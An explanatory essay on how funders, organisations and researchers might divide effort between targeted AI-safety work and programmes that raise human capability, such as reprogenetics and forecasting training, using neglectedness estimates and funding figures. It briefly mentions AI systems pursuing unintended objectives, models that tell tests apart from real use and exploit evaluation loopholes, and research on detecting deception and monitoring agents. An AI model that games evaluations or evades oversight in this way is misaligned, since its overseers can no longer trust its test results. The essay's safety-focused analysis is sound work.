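# Dividing limited effort between targeted AI-safety projects and programmes to raise human capability

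## What are the two kinds of effort, and who has to choose between them?

Advanced AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, is artificial intelligence that can match or exceed humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers believe it could cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and they call the chance of such an outcome existential risk. People who want to lower that risk can work on AI systems and the rules around them, or they can try to make people and institutions better at solving problems in general, including those posed by AI. Both kinds of effort draw on the same limited money, researchers and time.

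### Why some researchers fear advanced AI

Developers train modern AI systems on data and feedback rather than writing out each behaviour by hand, so a system can end up pursuing objectives that nobody intended. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls such a system misaligned. Alignment means that a system's objectives match the ones people meant it to have, and the word is also used for the research that tries to achieve this. This definition doesn't specify which people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who sees the central challenge as aligning machine objectives with human values, which requires more than matching one company's intentions.

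A misaligned system of modest ability is mostly a nuisance, because its developers can notice the fault and retrain it. The fear is of systems that can out-plan the people supervising them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) follows an international scientific review in defining loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2025), says in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that humanity gets only one attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures, but in his view the first failure here kills everyone, so theory and foresight would have to replace trial and error.

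According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a system perfectly aligned with its developers stays controllable, but good enough safety measures might also keep an unaligned one under control. Researchers dispute whether any measures would be good enough for a highly capable system. A 2025 article from Brookings, the Washington think tank, argued that other AI risks are more urgent and should get most of policymakers' and AI researchers' time, though it accepted that protective measures will become necessary as systems approach human-level generality.

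### The two routes

A narrow project aims to reduce AI risk through a few specific causal paths. Alignment research is the standard example. Another is evaluation, where testers check a system for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that such testing has become harder to do reliably, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Narrow projects also include control measures, such as monitoring what a system does and restricting what it can access, as well as regulation and company policy. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most of these initiatives remain voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

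A human-capability programme makes people or institutions better at solving problems in general, through biology, training, tools or organisation. Examples:

- Reprogenetics, which Benson-Tilsen defines in *New cause area* (2026) as biotechnology that lets parents make genomic choices for their future children. It is one form of human intelligence amplification, the umbrella term for any method that substantially raises the problem-solving ability of living or future people.
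- Courses in reasoning and forecasting, which train people to weigh evidence and put probabilities on future events.
- Decision tools, including AI systems built to help people reason and coordinate. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* lists these among its high-priority areas.
- Better education, more effective political institutions and less corruption, which a 2013 lecture summary, GCRI's *Nick Beckstead Gives Lecture on Shaping the Far Future*, describes as making humanity more capable of addressing global challenges.

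Some projects have features of both routes. A course that trains new alignment researchers raises human ability but directs it at one problem, so it belongs with the targeted projects. An AI tool that helps a ministry think more clearly about many issues, from pandemics to tax, is a programme to raise human capability, even though AI engineers build it.

### Broad and targeted, and what the words mix together

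The distinction between broad and targeted efforts comes from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Broad attempts to shape the future rely on unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects, the consequences that spread from an action through everyone it touches. Targeted attempts aim at specific effects, or at a relatively narrow class of ripple effects. Improving education for talented young people is very broad, stopping an asteroid from hitting Earth is very targeted, and teaching children to be good stewards of the future is somewhere in between. Beckstead wrote in the thesis that nobody knew where on this spectrum the best opportunities lay. In a talk two months later, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, he described the choice as one between focusing on specific pivotal challenges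 and improving humanity's capacity to deal with a wide range of them.

In *What is a 'broad intervention' and what is a 'narrow intervention'?* (2015), Robert Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours listed six things people might mean by "broad". They include the length of the path to impact, the number of paths, the range of possible futures in which a plan works, and the number of weak steps along the way. In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt (2015) used "direct" or "indirect" for the length of the path and "narrow" or "broad" for the number of paths. The EA Forum's reference entry *Broad vs. narrow interventions* illustrates the extremes. Bed nets save lives in one way and in three steps (distribution, installation, protection from mosquitoes), while promoting peace could lower existential risk in countless ways, each involving a long sequence of events.

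The two dimensions need separate treatment, as a simple example shows. Suppose a plan has four steps, each with an 80% chance of working if the earlier ones did. The whole plan then has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, chance of working. Adding a second, fully independent path of the same kind raises the chance that at least one works to about 65%. If both paths share their first step, the chance is about 61%. Adding more paths after that step can never raise it above 80%, because extra paths protect a plan only against failures that come after the paths divide.

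The table places the examples on both dimensions. The placements are rough because what counts as a step is partly arbitrary (Wiblin suggests ignoring anything at least 99% likely to happen).

| Effort | Steps before AI risk falls | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| Control measures | Few: a developer installs a monitor, it catches a dangerous act, staff respond | Few |
| Evaluations | Few: a test reveals a danger, the developer or regulator acts on it | Few |
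| Alignment research | Several: a method works, it still works on stronger systems, leading developers adopt it | Few |
| AI regulation | Several: a law passes, an agency enforces it, the required practice really lowers risk | Few |
| Decision tools | Several: the tool works, officials and researchers use it, their decisions improve | Many |
| Reasoning courses | Several: the habits last, and the people who have them reach posts where judgement matters | Many |
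| Better institutions | Many: reform wins, survives, and improves decisions, including those about AI | Many |
| Reprogenetics | Many: the science works, the law allows it, parents choose it, the children grow up, some of them help | One until the children grow up, then many |

Reprogenetics is hard to classify because it fits a pattern Wiblin describes, with few routes at first and many after a certain step, so its later breadth depends on getting past an early bottleneck. How broad it is also depends on what its supporters expect from it. By Benson-Tilsen's account, the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky mainly hopes that very smart people would solve alignment, which is a single path with many steps. Cotton-Barratt is "particularly suspicious" of plans that combine a single path with many steps, because one mistake in the reasoning can make the whole plan fail. Benson-Tilsen himself expects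 other benefits too, such as a society with plenty of human genius feeling less need to build AGI. If he is right, the programme is broader than Yudkowsky's version of it.

Neither dimension measures how much good a plan does if it works. Wiblin grants that a narrow plan can make up for its fragility by having a very large effect through its one path. "Narrow project" therefore refers to the number of paths, not the size or difficulty of the work.

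### "Human capability" is several different things

In a later interview with Wiblin (2017), *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*, Beckstead divided the general route into improving individual judgement, improving collective judgement, and changing the values and cultural influence of whoever makes the crucial choices. His examples included smarter people, better education and the forecasting research of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He called this area fuzzier than preventing global catastrophes and had weaker opinions about what to do in it.

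The four programmes listed above depend on different things. Reprogenetics needs advances in reproductive biology and willing parents, and it does nothing for the brains of people already alive. A reasoning course can start next month with working adults, but it achieves little if they do not keep the habits outside the classroom. Decision tools built on AI are only as trustworthy as the AI inside them, so part of the alignment problem applies to them too. Institutional reform can fail for political reasons even when the people involved are capable. A discouraging result about one programme is therefore weak evidence about the others. Moral objections to one do not carry over to the others either. A reader who accepts every charge of eugenics that commenters make against reprogenetics under *New cause area* can still fund forecasting courses.

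Even people who agree on raising IQ can have different aims. A commenter in the same discussion claimed, without giving a source, that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that works against lead poisoning, raises IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen said this would be good if true, but that he cares most about having more very smart people, and that lead can be removed only once. Another commenter replied that the world may have a greater shortage of people who carry out existing ideas than of people who invent new ones, which would favour raising the average. Someone could therefore reasonably support lead removal but not reprogenetics, or the reverse, even though both aim to raise intelligence.

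### Funders, organisations and individuals

A funder has the most freedom, because ungranted money can go to almost any project. When Wiblin interviewed Beckstead, he was a programme officer at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, whose science programme had until then placed its largest bets on gene drives to control mosquitoes, substitutes for animal products and a neuroscience laboratory. Beckstead had grown less sceptical of targeted work over the years, but he said that most of the grants he had recommended were too recent to judge. Funders in this area usually have to make their next decision before the last one has shown results. They also need people able to use the money, whichever kind of work they fund.

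An organisation is less free to choose because it has staff hired for one purpose, equipment, donors with expectations, and a reputation that all its projects share. One critic of *New cause area* argued that reopening debates about genetic enhancement damages the effective altruism movement, a community that tries to do the most good with limited resources, by hurting its credibility in global health and driving away potential members. If the critic is right, a group that adds reprogenetics to its agenda also harms its other work. An institute set up only for reprogenetics has no other programmes to put at risk, though it may still harm the wider movement.

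For an individual, the choice depends largely on what that person can already do. Beckstead states in his thesis that his claims concern priorities for the world in general, and that the best course for a particular person could vary much more. In the 2017 interview, he suggested industry research posts for strong quantitative students interested in deep learning, government jobs for people who think well about politics and institutions, and immunology or vaccine research for biologists.

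A stem-cell biologist's years of laboratory craft are exactly what reprogenetics needs, but little of that craft helps with training or testing an AI system, so a biologist who moved to alignment would start close to the level of a new student. The study *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* found something similar across science, where the impact of research declines as scientists move further from their past focus. A reviewer for The Unjournal (2025) praised the study's data but thought it under-explored the benefits of switching, and noted other possible explanations for the decline, including the timing of rewards and changing journal preferences. The size of the true penalty is therefore less certain than the decline itself.

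Benson-Tilsen did switch, in the opposite direction. He spent seven years on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in the field, and according to Mother Jones (2026) concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the problem. His profile on the funding site Manifund now reads "former AGI alignment at MIRI, now human intelligence enhancement". But he did not become a laboratory scientist, and he writes that he is not a trained biologist. He contributes technical road maps and public argument, and offers to pay qualified experts to criticise both. What can move from one route to the other is therefore mostly uncommitted money, students who have yet to specialise, and generalists in strategy, policy and fundraising.

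### What the choice depends on

People who agree on all these definitions can still divide their effort very differently, depending on how they answer some further questions:

- How much would one more researcher or dollar add on each route, given what others are already doing there?
- How well can anyone foresee the problems that advanced AI will pose? A targeted plan needs the right target.
- Can the researchers and AI systems available now solve enough of the safety problem, or is it beyond them, as Benson-Tilsen came to think?
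- How large a gain could each capability programme deliver, taken separately, and after how many years?
- How long is left before advanced AI arrives? A child born today will not be doing research for two decades or more.
- Would more capable people mostly make AI safer, or would enough of them go to work on building it that the danger came sooner?
- If several of these stay open, how should a funder who must commit money this year split it?

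## What is one more researcher or dollar worth on each route?

The marginal value of a route is the good that one more researcher or dollar would do there, given the effort it already receives. It can be far lower than the route's average value. Immunising children does a great deal for global health, but according to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, it is less likely to be a top opportunity for new donors because governments and several large foundations already pursue it.

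### Three ratios that multiply

Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, devised the usual method of estimating marginal value, and 80,000 Hours later made it quantitative with help from staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The method takes its name from its three factors: importance, tractability and neglectedness. Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, defines each factor as a ratio:

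- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in effort ÷ extra person or dollar

When the three are multiplied, the middle terms cancel, leaving good done per extra person or dollar.

Suppose a hypothetical field has 500 people, and solving its whole problem would lower existential risk by 5 percentage points, so each 1% of the problem is worth 0.05 points. Suppose also that 1% more effort solves another 0.1% of the problem. One recruit adds 0.2% to the effort, and so lowers existential risk by 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001 percentage points, or one chance in 100,000. In a field of 5,000 people, a recruit would add only 0.02% to the effort and, if the other two factors stayed the same, would be worth a tenth as much.

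The framework suits separate problems, such as malaria and factory farming. Safety research and human intelligence amplification share a goal, so comparing them requires defining a separate "problem" for each. The importance of safety research is how far existential risk would fall if the research succeeded. The importance of amplification is how far that risk would fall if the technology worked, after allowing for the chance that it comes too late. If an effort does more harm than good, its importance is negative, and the fact that few people work on it is no reason to add more.

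### Why crowding lowers the value of the next worker

The example kept tractability fixed while the field grew tenfold. Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect this in a field with many separate problems, where some are far harder than others but the hard ones are no more valuable on average. Suppose ten problems take one person-year each, ten take ten, and ten take a hundred. The three groups take 10, 100 and 1,000 person-years respectively, and solving each group does about the same amount of good. If people start with the easy problems, each further portion of benefit therefore takes ten times as much work as the last.

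Returns of this kind are logarithmic. If V is the total good done, R the effort so far and k a constant for the field, then:

V = k × ln R, and the marginal value is k ÷ R

So marginal value is inversely proportional to the effort already present. Each doubling of effort adds the same amount, k × ln 2 (about 0.69k), whether the field has ten people or ten thousand.

Because researchers don't know which problems are easiest, Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field that works on all its problems at once. The field had 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. If returns were logarithmic, a unit of effort added after 1,000 units would be worth a fifth as much as one added after 200. In his model it was worth about a quarter as much, so returns declined only a little more slowly.

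His argument doesn't cover a field in which one discovery outweighs all the others, and alignment might be such a field. Kwa offers a different justification for the logarithm in that case. If the effort needed could lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude, each doubling of effort has roughly the same chance of solving the problem. This justification rests on ignorance of how much effort is needed, so anyone who knows more about the problem has reason to drop the logarithm.

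Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who found that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially. This suggests that returns are logarithmic. New drug approvals in the United States follow a similar pattern, although Cotton-Barratt accepts that running out of easy discoveries may not be the only cause.

### How many people and how much money

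EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, a second-hand compilation, estimates that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents across 68 organisations in 2025, and AI governance and policy about 500. It estimates that the combined total is growing by about 25% a year. These figures cover only organisations that brand themselves as AI safety. The same page cites an 80,000 Hours estimate that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers at large companies and universities.

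The number of safety staff at the companies themselves is hard to establish. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimated that these staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Mentat, an anonymous website, she counted 373 people, or 3.4% of staff. Her count left "safety role" undefined, though alignment research and content moderation are very different jobs. The number also varied by company, from two or three people at xAI to about 200 at OpenAI.

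Philanthropic money for AI safety is growing much faster than the number of people working on it. The entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $566 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Both totals are rough, because they count some money twice when one funder gives to another. The 2026 total also includes money for other causes. Coefficient's $1 billion is its allocation to catastrophic risks in general, and the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate for a programme that also covers biological threats and AI's effects on young people. The totals may also miss some money, because Coefficient's public database leaves out some large AI grants, including one of $160 million.

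Far fewer figures are available for human intelligence amplification. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on existential risk, set aside $2–4 million for a 2026 round on human self-enhancement and empowerment. Benson-Tilsen speaks as though only a couple of people work on accelerating the field.

Spending on AI capabilities is far larger than any of these sums. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose...*, puts it at roughly 100 times the investment in alignment. The framework does not use such ratios, although people often cite them to show that safety is neglected. Its neglectedness term depends only on the effort already going into safety. The ratio would matter if the outcome depended on safety's share of all AI work. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is proportional to S ÷ (S + C), where S is safety effort and C is capability effort.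 With C at 100 times S, a new safety worker is still worth about 98% of what the first one was. Crowding within safety would then hardly matter until safety became a much larger share of all AI work.

That model fits some safety work better than others. Every new AI system needs testing and monitoring, so this work grows with the industry. A theoretical result about alignment, once found, could be used for every system it applies to, so Cotton-Barratt's picture of problems solved one by one fits theoretical work better.

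### The 3000th, the 300th and the 3rd

Benson-Tilsen asks whether his readers would rather be the 3000th person working on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the 3rd on accelerating human intelligence amplification. He means the question rhetorically, but if returns are logarithmic, one more worker is worth k ÷ 3,000 in safety, k ÷ 300 in regulation and k ÷ 3 in amplification. Each field has its own k, which is proportional to the value of doubling the effort there. A doubling would have to be worth 1,000 times as much in safety as in amplification, or 100 times as much in regulation, for one more worker to be worth the same.

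Going from three people to 3,000 takes almost exactly ten doublings. If k were the same for both fields, growing amplification from three people to six would do as much good as growing safety from 1,500 to 3,000. A reader who finds this absurd either thinks doubling safety work is worth far more than doubling amplification work or doubts that returns are logarithmic in a field of three people.

Whether a factor of 1,000 is plausible depends partly on how much tractability varies, because the value of a doubling is importance times tractability. Kwa argues that tractability varies less than people assume. He starts from a typical problem, where doubling the effort gives a 10% chance of solving it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for about the same chance, and he thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. If a problem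 were ten times more tractable, one doubling would solve nearly all of it, and such opportunities rarely stay open. Most problems worth considering therefore fall within a hundredfold range of tractability.

On that view, tractability alone can't make up for a gap of 1,000, even if safety is at the easy end of the range and amplification at the hard end. Safety would also have to be at least ten times as important. That could be true if, for example, success would be equally useful on either route but amplification would arrive in time in only one case out of ten.

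The round numbers make the gap look more certain than it is. Because even obscure problems usually attract somebody, 80,000 Hours assumes that a field receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise. Its scale treats that sum as equivalent to ten full-time staff. The table shows the effect of this assumption and of other ways of counting.

| Basis of the count | AI safety | Intelligence amplification | How much more a doubling of safety must be worth |
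|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen's contrast | 3,000 people | 3 people | 1,000 times |
| Technical staff at self-described safety organisations | 600 people | 3 people | 200 times |
| The same staff, with a minimum of ten people for amplification | 600 people | 10 people | 60 times |
| Philanthropic money, 2026 | $1.85 billion | $2–4 million | About 460–930 times |

Even the lowest of these figures puts safety research at a large disadvantage. But a factor of 60 is within Kwa's range for tractability, so someone who thinks safety problems are unusually tractable and amplification unusually hard could accept every figure in that row and still choose safety. The money row probably exaggerates the gap, because it compares nearly all safety philanthropy with a single funding round.

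Kwa's range also has exceptions, such as problems that are unsolvable in principle or that have no known plan of attack. The mathematician Richard Hamming gave the second reason for why nobody at Bell Labs worked on teleportation. Benson-Tilsen puts alignment in roughly the same position, saying in the discussion under *New cause area* that pouring more resources into it "basically doesn't help at the moment". If he is right, the tractability of alignment is close to zero and the headcounts hardly matter. A biologist who thinks that large gains in intelligence are out of reach could say the same about amplification. People who disagree about whether either route has a workable plan therefore can't settle the choice by comparing neglectedness.

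### Very small fields

The formula k ÷ R is least reliable for fields with almost nobody in them. It gives the first worker an infinite value, which can't be right. It can also mislead where a project needs a minimum amount of money, because doubling a smaller sum can achieve nothing. A commenter on Kwa's post gives the example of a Covid vaccine, on which nobody had spent anything when the disease appeared. Going from $1 million to $2 million would still have given no appreciable chance of success, because $2 million couldn't have paid for distribution to billions of people, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have given an appreciable chance.

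Another commenter there investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and concluded that it couldn't absorb donations, because he found no organisation to fund. He thinks that when nobody works in a field, it is often because some barrier keeps people out. Such a barrier would lower tractability in the same fields that look most attractive because they are neglected.

Thresholds are easy to see in small organisations. Benson-Tilsen's Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes reprogenetics, needed a minimum sum to keep operating. *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) reports that donors have now met it. Before that, each donation was worth something mainly because others might supply the rest. Now a small donation can pay for some useful work by itself. A laboratory programme to develop a new stem-cell technique would have a far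 higher minimum, and a few hundred thousand dollars could fall well short.

80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase at very small scales but isn't sure, because the first efforts in an unexplored field also produce information. They can show that a problem is easier than anyone thought, or that it is hopeless and others should avoid it. A few thorough reviews of Benson-Tilsen's technical road maps could plausibly provide such information about reprogenetics, and would cost little compared with any laboratory programme.

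Returns can diminish more slowly in young fields than a logarithmic curve implies. Cotton-Barratt reports that Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of contributors in various fields, and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in new ones. If V = k × √R, the marginal value is proportional to 1/√R. With the same k, one more person is then worth about 32 times as much in a field of three people as in a field of 3,000, compared with 1,000 times as much under a logarithmic curve. Cotton-Barratt points out that counting first-rate contributors is a crude way to measure progress, and safety, with 3,000 people, may be too large to count as a new field. Still, the calculation shows how much the factor of 1,000 depends on the shape of the curve, which nobody has measured for either route.

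### Where the field ends

The philosopher Toby Ord uses neglectedness to reach the opposite conclusion from Benson-Tilsen. According to the EA Forum entry on broad and narrow interventions, he points out that broad interventions receive tens of thousands of times more funding than narrow ones, so people who reasonably disagree about the merits of the two should still prefer narrow ones at the margin.

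Ord and Benson-Tilsen can both be right, because they are counting different things. Ord's broad interventions include things like education and the general advance of science, on which governments spend vast sums. Benson-Tilsen counts only people who are deliberately trying to bring about large increases in human intelligence. One more dollar for schools would add to trillions already spent, while one more for Benson-Tilsen's project would add to a few million at most. Ord's argument is therefore a strong reason not to fund general education as a way of reducing AI risk, but it has little force against a capability programme that hardly anyone funds.

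His ratio has probably also shrunk. Ten thousand times the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026 would be $18.5 trillion, a large fraction of the world's annual output, and counting narrow work on pandemics and nuclear war would raise the required sum further. His argument would still hold against most ordinary public spending if the ratio were in the thousands, or even the hundreds.

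Whether reprogenetics is neglected depends on which technologies are counted, and Benson-Tilsen's answer is "No and yes." Large research fields study DNA sequencing, gene editing and reproductive technology, and several companies work on embryo selection or on making eggs and sperm from other cells. He considers the technologies a step or two beyond these neglected. He says that academic scientists feel pressure to avoid unnecessary controversy and that funding rules restrict research on human embryos. His call for projects, *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification* (2026), lists microfluidics, cell engineering and statistical genetics among the relevant areas, and says that many of the projects he wants to see have no specific connection to raising intelligence.

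What one more researcher would achieve doesn't depend on how many others we count as working on the problem. Suppose three people work directly on amplification and 3,000 others do biology that happens to help. Another direct researcher increases the effort by a third if only the three count, but by about 0.03% if everyone does. Tractability is lower under the narrower count, because doubling the work of three people solves much less of the problem than doubling the work of 3,003. 80,000 Hours counts only direct effort and gives a lower tractability score to problems that progress mostly through indirect effort. Its example is ageing, where few institutes study the causes directly and most advances probably come from general biomedical research.

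Benson-Tilsen's contrast compares only neglectedness, and it uses the boundary that most favours his case. A fair comparison would lower the tractability of amplification to allow for the biology already under way. It should also lower the tractability of safety, because engineers who make commercial AI systems more reliable solve some problems that safety researchers would otherwise work on. The published counts don't show how large either correction should be. Some funding is hard to assign to one route. Manifund lists Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, among AI-safety funders, although the foundation also supports work on reason and democracy. Manifund notes that Jaan Tallinn, who finances much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving, includes AI assistance for human intelligence among his priorities.

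### Choosing an area within AI safety

The 3000th person in AI safety may be the tenth in their research area. Research areas differ in value, so an average across the whole field can mislead as much as a badly drawn boundary around it.

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which technical areas are most promising. They divided AI reliability and security research into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate those they knew. Only 53 took part, about one in ten, and gave 546 assessments, roughly five per area. The survey ran from December 2024 to March 2025.

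Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with two statements about each area. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's "promise" score, out of 25, is the product of its two average ratings.

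| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
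| Testing for cyberattack ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

The exact order is not very reliable. Three people rated the top area's importance and four rated its tractability, so one different answer could have moved it down the list. The fourth-ranked area had nine ratings on each scale. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because they had too few ratings, and they ask readers to treat the results as directional.

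The broad pattern is more believable. Respondents favoured evaluation and monitoring over theory, and work on the mathematics of how neural networks learn came near the bottom. Several kinds of security work scored high on importance but low on tractability. Controlling access to AI systems, for example, scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. A low tractability score may only mean that $10 million isn't enough, which is another case of a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes lasting several years for these areas.

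The survey has serious gaps as a guide to choosing between the two routes. It didn't cover governance or human capability, so it can rank options only within technical safety. Its threshold for severe harm is far below human extinction, and an area that helps to prevent a $10 billion accident may do little against a system that can out-plan its developers. The researchers recruited respondents largely by contacting people who had published in each area, and they may overrate their own subject. The promise score is also a product, but it doesn't measure marginal value, because scoring 5 for "strongly agree" and 4 for "agree" doesn't make the first area 25% more important.

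The tractability statement is useful to a donor because it concerns a fixed $10 million rather than a doubling of effort, so the answers already take some account of how crowded an area is. This also means they may have become outdated quickly. Ten million dollars was about 1.8% of the philanthropic total for 2025 and is about 0.5% of the total expected for 2026. If much of the new money has gone to the areas that respondents liked best, another $10 million there now buys less.

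All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. This partly counts against Benson-Tilsen's claim that more resources for alignment barely help. But much of the work they favoured would detect dangerous behaviour, and he could welcome better detection while still holding that nobody knows how to make a superhuman system safe. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a separate panel of experts judged that pragmatic, cost-effective efforts would make AI harms less severe. Even with these efforts, they put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5% for all 24 risks, and above 10% for several, including dangerous capabilities.

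### Who else would do the work, and whose money it is

When a researcher declines a post, someone else eventually fills it. Cotton-Barratt argues that the average value of research would be the right measure only if work left undone today could never be done later. Somebody usually does it later, so a researcher's contribution is how much further ahead the field is at each future date than it would otherwise have been.

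Under logarithmic returns, this lead shrinks as the field grows. At 25% annual growth, the rate that EA Crux Project gives for AI safety, the lead from one extra year of work halves about every three years. The lead lasts if nobody else enters the field, which strengthens the case for amplification if that field would otherwise stay small. If a large funder is likely to arrive in five years anyway, the work it funds will soon overtake early work there too. Early work may still have helped attract that funder, which could be worth more than its technical results.

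The same reasoning applies to donors. Coefficient Giving argues in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that outside donors can usually find grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective, partly because Good Ventures, its main source of money, isn't well placed to support some areas and organisations. Coefficient has an interest in attracting partners, but this reason is plausible. When one funder supplies more than half the money, whatever it can't support stays neglected even in a crowded field. A donor who is free to fund such projects should compare amplification with them, not with the average safety grant.

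Small funding rounds also suggest that good proposals go unfunded. Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai, an initiative it houses, received 581 applications for a $1 million round that closed in July 2026. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and the money covered 33 projects. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Some of the rejected proposals were surely poor, but early-stage safety work in 2026 was less crowded with funding than a total of $1.85 billion implies.

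Money and people are scarce to different degrees. Expected safety giving more than tripled between 2025 and 2026. If returns are logarithmic in each year's spending, the next dollar in 2026 is worth about 31% of what it was worth in 2025. The fall is smaller if returns depend on all the money ever spent, as Cotton-Barratt's version implies. A 25% rise in staff over the same year would have cut the value of the next worker by only a fifth. Giving came to about $0.5 million for each of the 1,100 people counted in 2025, and with 25% more staff it would reach about $1.3 million per person in 2026. These ratios are imperfect because companies and governments, rather than philanthropists, pay many of those people. Grants can also turn money into staff. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers up to $200,000 to people who want to move into AI safety or biosecurity. But training takes time,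 and until enough new people are trained, a capable safety researcher is harder to replace than a donation. On these figures, the case for switching to amplification is stronger for a donor than for someone who already does safety research well.

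## When the future is hard to foresee, is general capability the safer investment?

Anyone who estimates marginal value must assume that somebody knows roughly which work will matter. If nobody can yet foresee the problems that advanced AI will pose, a carefully chosen safety project may address the wrong one, whereas people who are better at solving problems can work on whatever problems arise. People usually defend this argument by imagining altruists in earlier centuries, and the EA Forum entry on broad and narrow interventions collects three versions of this defence.

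### Three altruists too early to help

In Beckstead's version, someone in 1500 reads a novel that features a telephone and decides to help future people communicate quickly over long distances. He has no idea how a telephone might work, so drafting designs would waste his time. Beckstead thinks the man would do better to become a teacher, or to resist political and religious threats to science, and leave the inventing to later generations.

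Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, imagines an effective altruist in 1800 who knows almost nothing of modern economics, physics, biology or probability theory. If he tried to pick the one concrete issue that would matter most centuries later, he would almost certainly be wrong. But he might have guessed correctly that peace, philosophical reflection, cooperative institutions and wisdom would be worth promoting. Tomasik doubts that anyone today could do much better at picking a specific focus more than a few decades ahead.

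The essayist Gwern Branwen (2014), in *Optimal existential risk reduction investment*, imagines an Englishman in 1500 who concludes that preventing humanity's destruction is the most important task, and so spends his life researching the Devil and the Apocalypse, which helps nobody. By working, investing or making scientific discoveries, he could have added a little to the growth that eventually produced vaccines, rockets and the wealth to pay for work on real dangers. This is the most uncomfortable of the three for AI-safety researchers, because the Englishman has the right goal and works hard at it but is wrong about the danger.

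All three stories assume that people far from a problem can't pick the right specific work but can strengthen the people who will eventually face it. Tomasik goes further, arguing that on many concrete issues an action is about as likely to do harm as good, so its expected value is close to zero, while broad improvements do some good on average. He accepts, however, that a correct specific guess would have high leverage.

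The EA Forum entry presents the argument as one about historical track record, but the argument is a thought experiment whose inventor already knows that science and industry were about to take off. A pious donor in 1500 who wanted to strengthen future generations might well have endowed a monastery. Choosing which general quality to promote also takes some foresight, and the three writers disagree on the answer even with hindsight. Branwen says his Englishman should have promoted economic growth and science. Tomasik deliberately leaves technology and growth off his list because he isn't sure that speeding them up is good, and he prefers "more wisdom" to "more intelligence" as a slogan. Someone could accept Tomasik's whole argument and still refuse to fund human intelligence amplification.

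### Ord's reply, and how far it goes

Toby Ord thinks that comparisons with earlier centuries mislead. For most of history the threats to humanity's survival were natural ones, such as asteroids. As he told the Los Angeles Review of Books, the risks that people pose to themselves rose above this background only in the 20th century, with the atomic bomb. Most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the middle of that century, so specific work on those technologies should achieve much more than similar efforts could have achieved in 1500. (His point about how little funding such work receives is a separate argument.)

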